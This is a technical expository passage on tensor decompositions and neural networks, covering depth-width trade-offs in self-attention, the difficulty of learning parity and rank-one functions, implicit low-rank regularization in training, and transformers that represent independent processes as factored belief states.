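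Experiments with the more usual tanh activation agree with the theorem. On sequences of length 20, one- and two-layer networks with tanh only between layers failed to learn parity, and networks with four or eight layers needed more than 50 hidden units per layer. A network that applied tanh at every step needed fewer than 20. Networks with products needed only five units to track five parities at once. On text by Shakespeare, ordinary recurrent networks improved consistently with depth, while CP networks improved from one layer to two and then levelled off, although Lizaire and colleagues did not tune the number of terms closely.

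### Self-attention as a polynomial

A transformer represents each element of the sequence, such as a word, by a vector whose length is the network's width, w. A *self-attention* layer computes three weighted versions of the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and each position receives the weighted sum of all the values. A layer usually does this several times in parallel, in *heads* that each have their own learned weights, and then applies a small ordinary network at each position.

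Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, remove the softmax and the activation functions. With a single head, the output at position i is then

yᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ⟩·Vxⱼ,

where Q, K and V are matrices of weights. Each summand contains xᵢ once and xⱼ twice, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 3. The next layer uses these outputs in all three places, which triples the degree, and L layers give degree 3^L. Six layers reach 729, and twelve reach 531,441.

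For example, let every vector be a single number and every weight 1. The first layer gives yᵢ = xᵢS, where S is the sum of the squares of all the inputs. The second layer gives xᵢS⁴ and the third xᵢS¹³, which has degree 27. If we split the inputs into two groups, S = A + B, where A and B are the sums of squares within each group. S¹³ then expands into 14 terms, each a power of A times a power of B, and the separation rank is 14.

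A wider network has many different sums like S, and after one, two, three or four layers its output combines products of 1, 4, 13 or 40 of them. Ten sums give 10, 715, 497,420 and about two billion different products. If there were far more sums than factors, each new layer would roughly triple the number of digits in this count. With ten sums the factors soon repeat, and a new layer never multiplies the count by more than 3⁹, about 20,000. So depth adds a great deal while the width is large compared with the number of factors, and less afterwards.

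### Where extra depth stops paying

Levine and colleagues prove this pattern for the separation rank between two equal halves of the inputs, for almost all weights. If L is less than log₃ w and there are H heads, the base-3 logarithm of the separation rank lies between

3^(L−2)·(log₃(w − H) − L + 2 − log₃ 2) and ½(3^L − 1)·log₃(w + H).

The separation rank therefore grows double-exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, and a shallower network must be double-exponentially wider to compute the same function. The bounds are far apart: for four layers, ten heads and a width of 1,000, they are about 5 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹²⁰.

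When the depth L is greater than log₃ w, where w is the width, the logarithm of the separation rank lies between about ½wL and 2wL, apart from smaller corrections. For a width of 1,000, this happens after about six layers. Doubling the depth then increases the logarithm about as much as doubling the width. A shallower network of polynomially greater width can exceed the deeper one's separation rank, but whether it can compute the same function is an open question.

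To test this, they trained ordinary language models, with softmax and activation functions, at depths from 6 to 48 layers and sizes from 1 million to 600 million weights. When they compared small networks with the same number of weights, the deeper ones were no better and sometimes worse, which the theory had not predicted. Above a certain size, the deeper ones were clearly better.

For each depth, they estimated the width at which the next greater depth began to perform better. The six estimates closely fit the formula ln w = 5.039 + 0.0555·L, so this threshold width grows exponentially with depth, as predicted. But the theoretical threshold, w = 3^L, triples with each layer, while the fitted one grows by only about 6% per layer.

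| Layers | Width at the transition, from the fit | Width with log₃ w equal to the depth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 215 | 729 |
| 12 | 300 | 531,441 |
| 24 | 585 | 282 billion |
| 36 | 1,140 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The bounds therefore predict the shape of the trade-off but not which depth to choose. Every trained network with twelve or more layers was far beyond the theoretical threshold, yet depth still helped in many of them. Levine and colleagues base their recommendations on the fit. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, they suggest 80 layers instead of the 96 OpenAI used. For a trillion weights, they suggest 95 layers and a width of 30,000. These suggestions extrapolate from networks hundreds to thousands of times smaller.

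### All equal splits alike

In the convolutional networks of Cohen and colleagues, the separation rank is low between the two halves of the inputs and very high between odd and even patches. Levine and colleagues prove that in their simplified attention network, every split into two equal groups has the same separation rank. This is because the network sums over all positions with the same weights, so reordering the positions other than i does not change the output at position i, and such a reordering can turn any equal split into any other.

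They conclude that attention suits language, where a word may depend on a distant word as strongly as on its neighbour. But the result assumes that any vector can occur at any position. Real transformers add a position code to each vector, and the weights can use these codes to favour neighbours. So a trained network can learn to favour some splits over others, even though the architecture itself does not. The theorem also assumes that every position attends to every other, but the language models in the experiments attend only to earlier positions.

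### Small vocabularies

Language models look up each input symbol's vector in an embedding matrix, whose rank r cannot exceed the number of symbols in the vocabulary. If r is less than the width w, all the input vectors lie in an r-dimensional space, so the extra width adds no independent inputs for the first layer to multiply. *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) proves that the logarithm of the separation rank then grows at most like L·r instead of L·w, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the depth. When the vocabulary is small, adding depth should therefore become more useful than adding width at a smaller network size.

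They compared language models with 24 and 48 layers on vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 symbols. The deeper network began to outperform the shallower one when the shallower one's width was around the size of the vocabulary, so the change came at smaller widths for smaller vocabularies. A smaller vocabulary also means that the same number of symbols covers less text, so they ran a control with 2,000 symbols and an embedding matrix of rank 500. The deeper network began to do better when the shallower one's width reached 504. This is strong evidence for the bottleneck, because the theory predicted where the change would occur as well as its direction. The bottleneck may also explain why image models, which often use small vocabularies of pixel values, had seemed to need more depth than language models.

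In a 12-layer network of width 680, reducing the embedding rank to 16 lowered accuracy as much as removing a quarter of the weights. Google's language model ALBERT has a similar ratio of embedding rank to width, 128 to 4,096, and Wies and colleagues infer that it wastes weights in a similar way. Google's T5-11B has a bottleneck inside its attention layers, which expand vectors of about 1,000 numbers to 16,000 and then compress them again. Small networks with the same 16-fold expansion did no better than ordinary ones with 55% of the weights. Wies and colleagues project that T5-11B could be shrunk by almost half, but the networks they tested had at most 70 million weights, and T5-11B has 11 billion.

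### Attention and fixed mixing

MLP-Mixer, an image network, replaces attention with ordinary layers that alternately combine numbers across positions and within each position. Its weights between positions are fixed after training, while attention computes them from the inputs. *Transformer Vs. MLP-Mixer* (Navon and Bronstein, 2022) analyses a version with squaring neurons, in which each layer doubles the degree, whereas an attention layer triples it. The paper bounds the logarithm of this version's separation rank by a multiple of 2^L, compared with 3^L for attention. The Mixer would therefore need at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58, times as many layers to match attention's separation rank, and more if its own separation rank is below this upper bound.

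The gap applies to very large networks. One of their conclusions, that every Mixer is weaker than every comparable transformer, requires at least 13 layers and a width above 3¹³ (about 1.6 million). They also trained Mixers on two image tasks and one language task, and found the best accuracy at depths between one and two times log₂ w, where w is the width. They contrast this with an optimal depth of log₃ w for transformers, but the experiments of Levine and colleagues contradict that figure. At a width of 585, log₃ w is about six layers, while the fit to those experiments gives 24.

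### What the simplified networks leave out

Levine and colleagues defend removing the activation functions by citing an experiment in which other researchers put all of a language model's attention layers before its feed-forward layers. The rearranged model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.82, against 18.63 for the usual order and 29.2 for the best model before transformers. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only the attention layers combine positions. The result shows that alternating the two kinds of layer is not essential for predicting text, but the rearranged model still used softmax, so the experiment did not test removing it.

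Softmax exponentiates scores, and the exponential of xy cannot be written as a finite sum of products of a function of x and a function of y. As a result, even one attention layer with softmax generally has infinite separation rank when its inputs vary continuously, so the exact rank cannot distinguish deep networks from shallow ones. A useful version of the measure would have to count the products needed for a given accuracy, which these theorems do not do.

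The missing parts can also change how many layers a task needs. In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities of the next symbol depend on the last k symbols. A network can predict the next symbol by finding earlier places where the same k symbols occurred. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under assumptions about the attention patterns, that networks with only attention need a depth that grows with log₂ k to do this. Three attention layers with one head each are too few for orders of six or more. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two attention layers are enough for every order if the network also has ordinary layers or normalisation, which rescales the vectors. The second construction also uses an extra head, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added parts.

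### Tasks that relate three inputs

Separation rank is defined for two groups of inputs at a time, so it can miss how many separate inputs a function combines. In the simplified attention layer, each summand involves only two positions, i and j, so one layer never multiplies three different inputs together. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves a related limit for standard attention with softmax. In its Match3 task, the network receives N whole numbers and must decide for each one whether it and two others add up to a multiple of a given number. For one layer to do this, the product of the number of heads, the width and the number of bits of precision must grow almost in proportion to N. A single unit that attends to pairs of positions instead of single positions can do the task. The same limit is only conjectured for several ordinary layers.

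The proof also divides the inputs between two parties, but it counts the bits they must exchange instead of the products in a sum, so it works with softmax. More recent work uses similar arguments to study depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) considers depth-first search, which explores a network of N linked points by following each path as far as it goes before turning back. One attention layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to the output position, while two layers need only about N log N bits each. The result concerns bits per layer, not the total number of weights. *InfoFlow* (2026) gives another task that is easy for two layers and hard for one. For deeper networks, *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) cites proven lower bounds on the width that transformers need to apply a function repeatedly to its own output.

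In these newer results, input length matters as well as width, whereas the threshold of Levine and colleagues depends only on width. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) studies transformers of fixed depth that receive many blank symbols along with the input. Above a small minimum, extra width does not enlarge the class of problems they can solve, which depends only on whether the precision grows with the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill, 2025) shows that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems that no fixed-depth transformer can. One of these is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The depth that transformers needed to learn this task in training closely matched the theoretical requirement.

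## Learning product structure from data

A function with a short CP decomposition takes few numbers to write down but can still be hard to learn. Some functions with a single product term need exponentially many samples. Others need few samples, but the usual training method fails to learn them.

### One product that takes 2ᵈ samples to find

Suppose we know that a function f of d inputs between 0 and 1 is a single product f₁(x₁)·…·f_d(x_d), and we want to reconstruct it from its values at points we choose. In *Tractability of the approximation of high-dimensional rank one tensors*, Novak and Rudolf (2018) study this problem for factors with values between −1 and 1 whose r-th derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, which limits how abruptly a factor can change. They measure the error at the point where the reconstruction is worst.

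If M is at least 2ʳ·r!, the first 2ᵈ − 1 samples can be worthless. To see why, cut the range of every input in half. This divides the space of inputs into 2ᵈ boxes, so 2ᵈ − 1 samples miss at least one of them. Suppose they miss the box where every input is below ½, and let every factor be

fᵢ(t) = (1 − 2t)ʳ for t below ½, and 0 otherwise.

This factor is 1 at t = 0, and its r-th derivative is at most 2ʳ·r! in absolute value. The product of the d factors is 1 where all inputs are 0, and it is 0 outside the box, so every sample returns 0. The samples would be the same if f were minus this product, so any reconstruction is wrong by at least 1 for one of the two functions. Guessing zero without sampling has the same worst-case error, so with 30 inputs, a billion samples can fail to reduce it. Random sampling does not avoid the problem, since Novak and Rudolf show that the typical error for some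 function in the class is still at least 0.7 after 2ᵈ⁻¹ samples.

For r = 5 the threshold is 32 × 120 = 3,840, and at M = 3,840 the problem is hard for any useful accuracy. At M = 10, with a permitted error of 0.1, one random sample is enough to get started. A factor with five zeros can't exceed M/r! = 10/120, or about 0.083, because the derivative bound keeps it within that distance of the polynomial of degree at most four that matches it at those zeros, and that polynomial is zero. The whole product then has the same bound, so zero is an accurate enough answer. If every factor has at most four zeros, a random point avoids all of them with probability 1.

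### What one non-zero value makes possible

Once we know a point z where f is not zero, we can change one input at a time. Changing the i-th input affects only the i-th factor, so

f(x) = f(z) · ∏ᵢ [ f(z with its i-th input replaced by xᵢ) / f(z) ].

This turns the task into d separate problems with one input each. For yes/no inputs, one extra sample per input is enough. If f is a product of 20 functions, each of one yes/no input, 21 samples determine all 1,048,576 entries of its table, provided that the first sampled value is not zero. For continuous inputs, the number of samples grows like d^(1+1/r)·ε^(−1/r), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on how close f(z) is to zero.

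The hard part is therefore finding z. AND is the extreme case, since only one of the 2ᵈ entries in its table is non-zero. Novak and Rudolf prove that, for any M, the number of function evaluations needed no longer grows exponentially with d if the function is non-zero throughout a box that is not too small a fraction of the input space.

Bachmayr, Dahmen, DeVore and Grasedyck, who first posed the problem, searched for z with a fixed set of evenly spread points. With ten inputs, r = 5 and M = 10, their error bound only becomes useful after about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ points. Krieg and Rudolf (2018), in *Recovery algorithms for high-dimensional rank one tensors*, construct much smaller sets. One of their methods uses points on a diagonal, which differ from one another in every input. If each of ten factors has at most four zeros, then each factor is zero at no more than four of these points. The product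 is therefore zero at no more than 40 of them, so among 41 points there is at least one where it is non-zero.

Their algorithm involves no randomness, and its cost falls into three ranges.

| Bound M on the r-th derivative | For r = 5 | Samples needed for a fixed error ε |
|---|---|---|
| at most r! | up to 120 | at most about d² |
| between r! and 2ʳ·r! | 120 to 3,840 | a power of d that grows as ε shrinks |
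| at least 2ʳ·r! | 3,840 or more | exponential in d |

In the middle range, a factor can have many zeros near the midpoint of its input's range, but the size of such a factor stays below a fixed bound less than 1. So a product that exceeds ε can contain only a limited number of these factors. For every possible choice of the difficult inputs, the algorithm searches those inputs thoroughly and uses the diagonal for the rest.

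### Parity, which is never zero

Parity does not have this search problem. If the inputs are +1 or −1, the parity of a subset S is the product of the inputs in S, which is always +1 or −1. The learner must find which inputs belong to S. If it can choose its samples, d + 1 are enough, by the method above.

Random examples are also enough to find S. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, each example becomes a linear equation in d unknowns that are 0 or 1, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then quickly finds S from a number of examples proportional to d. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the average error, usually cannot find S quickly.

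A gradient is an average over examples, and averages carry little information about parities. There are 2ᵈ parities on d inputs, and any two of them are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs. If a quantity stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 of them. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion parities, so its correlation with almost all of them is 0.01 or less. In 1998 Michael Kearns proved that an algorithm that learns only from slightly inaccurate averages needs exponentially many of them to find an arbitrary parity.

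The theorem shows that every such algorithm fails on some parity, but not that any particular parity is hard. In practice, networks also fail to learn the parity of all the inputs, which is one fixed function. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove a hardness result for fixed parities with ReLU networks that have one hidden layer. Such a network can represent the parity of |S| inputs with |S| + 1 hidden units. They train it from Gaussian random weights, add random noise at each step, and score it by the average product of its output and the parity, which is 1 for a perfect network. After T steps the score is still within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, except with a probability of roughly T·e^(−|S|/18).

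For a parity of |S| = 500 inputs, e^(−|S|/18) is about 10⁻¹². For 100 inputs it rises to about 1/260, so the guarantee no longer holds after about 250 steps. The theorem also requires |S| to be at least 72 times the logarithm of a quantity that grows with the network's width and the number of training steps. The theorem explains why parities get harder to learn so quickly as |S| grows, but its constants are too loose to account for the failures that researchers see at moderate sizes.

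The proof is based on a single training step, in which the change in a hidden unit's weights depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is on. For a parity of |S| inputs and random Gaussian weights, the average square of this correlation is below 6·e^(−|S|/4), so when |S| = 100 a typical correlation is under 0.00001. The correlation is this small because the parity is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below |S|. Only the part of the unit's on/off function with degree |S| or higher can contribute, and that part is tiny for typical weights. The noise in the steps is then much larger than the signal, and the weights move at random.

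If all of a unit's weights are equal, however, its correlation with the parity of all the inputs can be as large as about 1/√d. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of regularity to show that gradient descent learns the full parity efficiently if the initial weights are randomly +1 or −1. Learning still succeeds if those weights have added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d, but a large enough constant amount of noise prevents it. Other researchers have built contrived networks that carry out Gaussian elimination as they train. So parity is hard for ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights when many inputs take part, but it is not hard to learn in itself. Networks can learn the parity of a small, fixed number of inputs efficiently.

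### Networks of products have the same difficulty

A network that multiplies may do no better at learning parity, even though parity is a single product. Suppose we train one product of twenty factors aₙ + bₙxₙ on the parity of all twenty inputs. The exact answer has every a equal to 0 and every b equal to 1. The part of the gradient that moves b₁ towards parity is the product of the other nineteen b's, which is 10⁻¹⁹ if they all start at 0.1.

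*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in networks that combine their inputs by multiplication along a tree, such as the hierarchical Tucker decomposition. Such a network can represent any logical formula in which each variable appears once, passing only two numbers along each branch. These formulas include every parity, so by Kearns's theorem gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps polynomial in d.

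Training can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the error. Furman and colleagues show that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum is a perfect solution, provided that its weights are the smallest that give the same function. Even without this condition on the weights, there is a path from any imperfect point to a lower error along which the error never rises.

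The remaining points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which some direction leads down. The proof shows that these occur only where the network uses no more numbers than a smaller set of branches could supply. For parity, there is an extremely flat one around the half-learned solution. Near it, the error can fall no faster than the distance moved raised to a power that is at least half the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, a move of 0.1 changes the error by about 10⁻¹⁰. The proof covers the exact average error over all inputs, not noisy training on a finite sample, but it shows that a network with no bad minima can still be impractical to train.

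### Terms that grow one at a time

In these examples, training fails to find certain functions. When several functions fit the data, training also selects one of them. A CP decomposition with enough terms can fit any set of examples exactly, but most of these fits are useless on new inputs. *Implicit regularization* is the tendency of training to select simple fits without an explicit instruction to do so.

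*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2021) examines how the terms grow during training. It uses *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The size of a term is the product of the lengths of its N vectors, one for each input. Gradient flow keeps the differences between the squared lengths of these vectors constant, so if all the vectors start close to zero, they stay nearly equal in length, each about size^(1/N).

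Two effects now combine. A change in one vector alters the term's size in proportion to the product of the other N − 1 lengths. The gradient that drives the change contains the same product. Multiplying the two and adding up the contributions of all N vectors gives

rate of change of size = N · γ · size^(2 − 2/N),

where γ measures how well the term's direction matches the one that reduces the error fastest. Small terms therefore grow slowly and large ones quickly.

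For N = 4 the exponent is 3/2. Suppose that two terms have the same constant γ and start with sizes 0.0001 and 0.00005. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one has reached only 0.0006, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 1,800. For a matrix, N is 2 and the exponent is 1, so growth is exponential and the smaller term would have reached ½. Once the leading term has fitted its part of the data, the remaining error points in a new direction, and another term can start growing rapidly.

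Razin and colleagues prove a formal version of this for the first term. For any chosen training time, if the initial weights are small enough, training follows the path of a model with only one term. The proof uses the Huber loss, which penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. It also requires the vectors within each term to start with equal length, and one term to start sufficiently far ahead of the rest. The initial weights may have to shrink exponentially as the training time grows.

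### Filling in a table

Learning a function from examples amounts to filling in a table from some of its entries. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) reports experiments on this task with tables of CP rank 1, sized 8 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 8 × 8 × 8. The model had enough terms to represent any table of these sizes, and the training objective did not penalize using many. Gradient descent from small random weights still found low-rank tables that closely matched the originals, and this tendency was stronger with smaller initial weights.

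The 2021 experiments used a 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 table of CP rank 5, with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries visible. The model had 1,000 terms, or 40,000 adjustable numbers. With small enough initial weights, only five terms grew substantially, and together they reconstructed the hidden entries accurately. A table of rank 5 has about 185 free numbers, so 2,000 visible entries were plenty. With fewer visible entries, training found solutions of lower rank than the true table, so it favours few terms even when the correct answer has more.

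Razin and Cohen show that, for matrices, the tendency of training toward low rank is not just a side effect of a tendency toward small numbers. In their example, a 2 × 2 matrix has rows (?, 1) and (1, 0), with the first entry unknown. Setting that entry to 0 gives the smallest solution. The matrix has rank 2 whatever the entry is, but it gets closer to a rank-1 matrix as the entry grows. They prove that if training drives the error on the three known entries to zero, then with probability at least one half over the random starting weights, the unknown entry grows without limit, so the matrix approaches rank 1 instead of the smallest solution.

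### Images that one term can fit

A preference for few terms helps only if a function with few terms can fit the data well. Razin and colleagues tested whether this is true of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two standard collections of 28 × 28 images. A function of such an image has 784 inputs, one per pixel. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, a single term has about 200,000 numbers and could fit even random labels on the 60,000 training images. They therefore reduced every pixel to black or white, which leaves 1,568 numbers per term.

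For each class, they trained models with 1 to 15 terms to output 1 for images of that class and 0 for the others. Always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of about 0.09. With the original images and labels, a single term fitted both the training data and new images well. When they shuffled the labels or replaced the images with noise, the error with one term stayed close to 0.09. Linear functions of the pixels also had an error near 0.09 on every dataset.

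This result is evidence about the data. It does not show that training from small weights would have picked one term, because the number of terms was fixed in advance and the weights started near 1 so that products of 784 numbers would not round to zero. The result is also less surprising than it sounds. A single term with positive factors is the exponential of a sum, so it can easily be near 0 for most images and near 1 for a few, which a linear function cannot. Across the images, evidence from separate pixels seems to combine well by multiplication.

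CP rank also doesn't depend on how the inputs are arranged. If we scramble the pixels of every image in the same way, the number of terms needed stays the same, although people can no longer recognise the images.

### Training and distance in deep networks

Networks that multiply up a tree do depend on how their inputs are arranged. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2022), in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the same growth law applies inside them. At each branching point the network adds up several products, and each product grows faster the larger it is. Training from near zero therefore tends to make only a few products large at each branching point. In an experiment with four inputs, this training recovered a low-rank table with an error of 0.005.

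In the matching convolutional networks, having few products at a branching point means a low separation rank between distant parts of an image, so training favours functions that depend mainly on nearby pixels. This suggests that training is partly responsible when convolutional networks fail at tasks that depend on distant pixels, a failure that researchers usually attribute to the networks' design. Razin and colleagues tested the idea by adding a term to the training objective that rewards higher ranks. The term significantly improved ResNet18 and ResNet34, two common convolutional networks, on tasks that relate distant parts of the input. The theory only motivates the method for these networks, because they use ReLUs instead of products, but the improvement shows that they could represent better solutions than ordinary training had found.

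### Which term comes first

When a model learns a matrix from tiny initial weights, it usually learns the largest component first. The order is less predictable for tensors. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) works out the whole course of training for targets whose terms use perpendicular vectors for each input, when the model sees every entry of the table.

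At the start of training, each term of the model overlaps slightly with each term of the target, and each of these overlaps grows independently. Suppose there are three inputs, and all three vectors of a model term have the same initial overlap σg with a target term of size λ, where σ is the scale of the initial weights and g is a random number. The overlap grows at a rate of λ times its square, so it would diverge after a time 1/(λσg). With two inputs, it grows at a rate of λ times itself and reaches 1 after a time ln(1/(σg))/λ. As σ shrinks, this second time depends less and less on g, so the target term with the largest λ is learned first. With three inputs, g matters as much as λ however small σ is. For example, a target term with λ = 2 and g = 0.4 takes a time 1.25/σ, while one with λ = 1 and g = 1 takes 1/σ, so the smaller term is learned first.

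Yarotsky and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small initial weights, training goes through these pairs in order of their times, skipping any pair whose model term has already taken off or whose target term the model has already learned. The error falls in steps, one for each pair that isn't skipped. If the model has fewer terms than the target, it learns only as many target terms as it has terms of its own, and these are not necessarily the largest.

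The theory of Yarotsky and colleagues covers addition modulo p, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The table of this function has a 1 where x + y = z and a 0 elsewhere. Over the complex numbers, it is a sum of p equally large terms built from waves. The network learns these terms in a random order, and each removes 1/p of the initial error. With real weights, pairs of waves combine into more complicated blocks, and Yarotsky and colleagues only conjecture how training proceeds.

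The same analysis shows that, with N inputs and initial weights of scale σ, training time grows like 1/σ^(N−2) as σ shrinks. Making the initial weights ten times smaller makes training ten times slower with three inputs and 10¹⁸ times slower with 20. Small initial weights therefore encourage few terms but also make it hard to learn any term that multiplies many inputs, which parity requires.

### How far the preference extends

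The results on CP decompositions assume gradient flow and small initial weights, but real training takes finite steps. In *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent*, Karnik, Veselovska and colleagues (2024) prove a comparable result for ordinary gradient descent from small random weights, but for a different kind of rank. They take a table with three inputs and apply a Fourier transform along the third, which gives a stack of matrices. The *tubal rank* is the largest rank among these matrices. Gradient descent recovers a table of low tubal rank from a limited number of measurements, even when the model has many more parameters than it needs. Smaller initial weights can make the error arbitrarily small, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. Tubal rank treats one input differently from the other two, so the theorem does not carry over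 to CP rank.

The preference extends to some related models. *Deep* CP decompositions use a product of several matrices to generate each vector, and a survey, *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025), describes an analysis in which training these also leads to a low CP rank. Razin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), cites later work that found similar tendencies in other types of network. However, *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) finds that the course of training a CP decomposition depends in a complicated way on the number of inputs, on whether the decomposition is symmetric, and on how the size of the model and its initial weights scale with the size of the table. The one-by-one growth of terms is therefore best understood as behaviour of the regime in which the weights start very small.

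## Experiments on transformers trained on independent processes

A network can store a rank-one tensor by holding either all its entries or only the vectors whose tensor product gives it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which method small transformers use, training them on data from hidden sources that the researchers had built. The tensors in these experiments are tables of probabilities.

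### Two coins

Suppose an observer thinks that one covered coin shows heads with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, and treats the coins as independent. The observer's belief about the pair is the tensor product of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), a matrix with rows (0.28, 0.42) and (0.12, 0.18). The numbers 0.7 and 0.4 determine all four entries. Summing each row recovers the belief about the first coin, and summing each column recovers the belief about the second.

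Suppose the observer learns only that the coins match. The matrix then has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), so its rank is 2. Each coin on its own still has a 50% chance of heads, so multiplying the two separate beliefs gives a matrix with 0.25 in every entry, which loses the information that the coins match.

The four entries of a joint table sum to 1, so the table can vary in three dimensions. The rank-one tables form a curved two-dimensional surface that spans all three dimensions, because it includes the four tables that are certain of both outcomes, and these are the corners of a tetrahedron. A network that stores the table itself therefore uses three dimensions even if the belief always has rank one, whereas a network that stores the two separate beliefs as a direct sum uses two.

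Storing separate beliefs takes less space than storing the joint table, but it makes some quantities harder to compute. The probability that the coins match is the sum of two entries of the joint table, so a weighted sum can compute it. With only the separate beliefs p and q, the network has to compute pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which requires some later part of it to multiply p and q.

### Belief states

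The training sequences in these experiments come from variants of the *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among a few hidden states and at each step emits a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Predicting the next token as well as possible requires a probability for each hidden state, given the past tokens. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, and it contains all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future ones.

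One of the processes, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. In Shai and colleagues' version, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. The token matches the new state with probability 0.6 and is each of the other two with probability 0.2. The belief is the list of probabilities of the three states given the tokens so far. If all three states start out equally likely, a token 0 changes the belief to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and a second 0 changes it to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). Each update multiplies the belief by a matrix that depends on the token and rescales the result to sum to 1. The probability of a sequence is thus computed from a product of matrices, one per token, so the sequence probabilities form a tensor train with the same matrices at every step.

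A transformer trained only to predict Mess3 tokens arranges its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, in the same pattern as the possible beliefs, a fractal inside a triangle. In a progress report, Simplex (2025), the research group where Shai and several of the colleagues work, describes this 2024 finding as the foundation of its later studies.

### Five processes in one stream of tokens

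The 2026 experiments run three Mess3 processes and two *Bloch Walks* at once. A single quantum bit can generate a Bloch Walk, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. Three numbers describe the state of a Bloch Walk, and one is fixed, so beliefs about the state vary in two dimensions, as they do for Mess3.

At each step, the three Mess3 processes each emit one of three symbols and the two Bloch Walks each emit one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations becomes a single token, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. For example, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2 become token 308. Changing the first symbol to 0 gives token 306. The two tokens encode the same symbols for four of the five processes, but nothing in the data marks them as related.

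Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 120 to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens, generated by five independent processes with three states each. A joint belief about all five processes is a table of 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, which varies in 242 dimensions because the probabilities sum to one, while five separate beliefs vary in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

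### When separate beliefs lose nothing

Suppose that the belief before a token is a tensor product of one vector per process, and that the update matrix for the token is a tensor product of one matrix per process. Then

(b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ b₅)(T₁ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅) = (b₁T₁) ⊗ … ⊗ (b₅T₅).

The new belief is again a tensor product, even after rescaling, so a belief that starts with rank one keeps rank one through any sequence of tokens. Summing the table over four of the processes gives the belief about the fifth, and multiplying the five beliefs recovers the table, so ten numbers determine all 243 entries.

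Shai and colleagues call such processes *conditionally independent*. One process can influence another, as long as the influence is visible in the tokens. For instance, the second process might change state more often whenever the first emits a 0. The token shows what the first process emitted, which determines the matrix to apply to the second, so a predictor can still update the two beliefs separately.

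### What the trained transformers stored

Shai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and counted how many directions account for 95% of the variance. This threshold affects the predicted number of dimensions. In the two-coin table, for example, if each belief typically strays by 0.15 from one half and the two vary independently, the third dimension holds only about 4% of the variance, so it isn't counted. For the five processes, reaching 95% takes 135 dimensions for the joint table and 10 for the separate beliefs.

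The trained transformer used 11 dimensions. The number began at about 100, dropped below 10 early in training, and then settled. A linear regression on the model's activations recovered the beliefs about all five processes. A model of width 480 gives stronger evidence, because it had room for the full joint table, which a width of 120 could not hold, and still used the separate form. Longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens made little difference. When Shai and colleagues linked the processes in a chain, so that each depended on the ones before it, the model used 10 dimensions.

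Shai and colleagues also predicted that the five beliefs would occupy perpendicular subspaces. To find each subspace, they varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations changed. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, which they take as evidence that the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. But dimensions add up whenever subspaces share no direction, whatever the angle between them. For example, two lines that meet at 10° still span a plane. The comparison therefore shows only that the subspaces overlap little.

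The second measure does depend on the angles. It fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two directions of each subspace, and the weaker directions continued to overlap. The first two matter most for the prediction, since they are enough to recover most of the shape of each belief.

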